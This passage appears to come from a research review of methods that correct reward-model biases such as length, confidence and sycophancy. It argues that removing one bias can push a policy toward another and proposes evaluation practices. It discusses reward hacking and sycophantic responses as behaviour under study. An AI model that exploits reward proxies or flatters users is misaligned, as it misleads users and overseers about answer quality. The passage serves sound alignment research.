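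Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with response length and subtracts that effect from the score. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-N selection compares. The correction improved the selected answers with two of the five reward models and made them worse with two others. Fein and colleagues' linear correction improved them with four of the five and made them worse with the other.

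### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without increasing another.

In five of the 30, the quality of the policy's responses fell in at least one setting. The evidence for two of these five, including Fein and colleagues' method, came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retest. Another twelve reported better responses but did not measure enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen either did not measure how the correction affected response quality or did not separate its effect from that of other changes. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which a length penalty seems especially likely to affect.

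Most of these methods have therefore not been shown to fail. To show that one works, Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short period of reinforcement learning, then compare the resulting responses with those from the original reward. The comparison should cover quality and, at a minimum, length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend:

- repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families
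- reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores
- judging quality by a standard that is independent of the reward
- trying weaker versions of the correction if quality falls, to see whether it was simply too strong

Even this would rule out substitution only among the traits that the developer measured.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection applies most directly to penalties and corrections in the reward. Papadatos and Freedman examined the responses that their corrected reward selected, but only for sycophancy. A penalty on sycophancy might also make answers longer. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts.

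The evidence for Shen and colleagues' product of experts is stronger, because people preferred the final policy's responses. That makes a serious loss of quality less likely, at least on similar prompts, but the policy could still have become more confident or more sycophantic.

Filtering, reweighting and group DRO are usually used to train classifiers, which don't control the inputs they receive, so the proof about policies doesn't apply directly, but a similar problem does occur. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that training an image classifier to ignore one known shortcut could make it rely more on another. Zhang and colleagues' tests on SICK and JOCI are better evidence than a test on the original dataset would be, but their method balances only the clues in the hypothesis. A model could still learn clues that depend on both sentences, like those in Feng and colleagues' dataset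 of code words.

Inoculation prompting has a different weakness, which is that the model still shows the trait under certain prompts. Measuring more traits in ordinary conversations would not reveal this, so a developer also has to test the model with different instructions.

The same objection applies to changing the labels or removing a faulty reward. Movva and colleagues checked their relabelled data by testing reward models on a fixed benchmark, which can't show how a policy trained with those reward models would behave. Removing the reward behind ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins still left the habit in OpenAI's training data.
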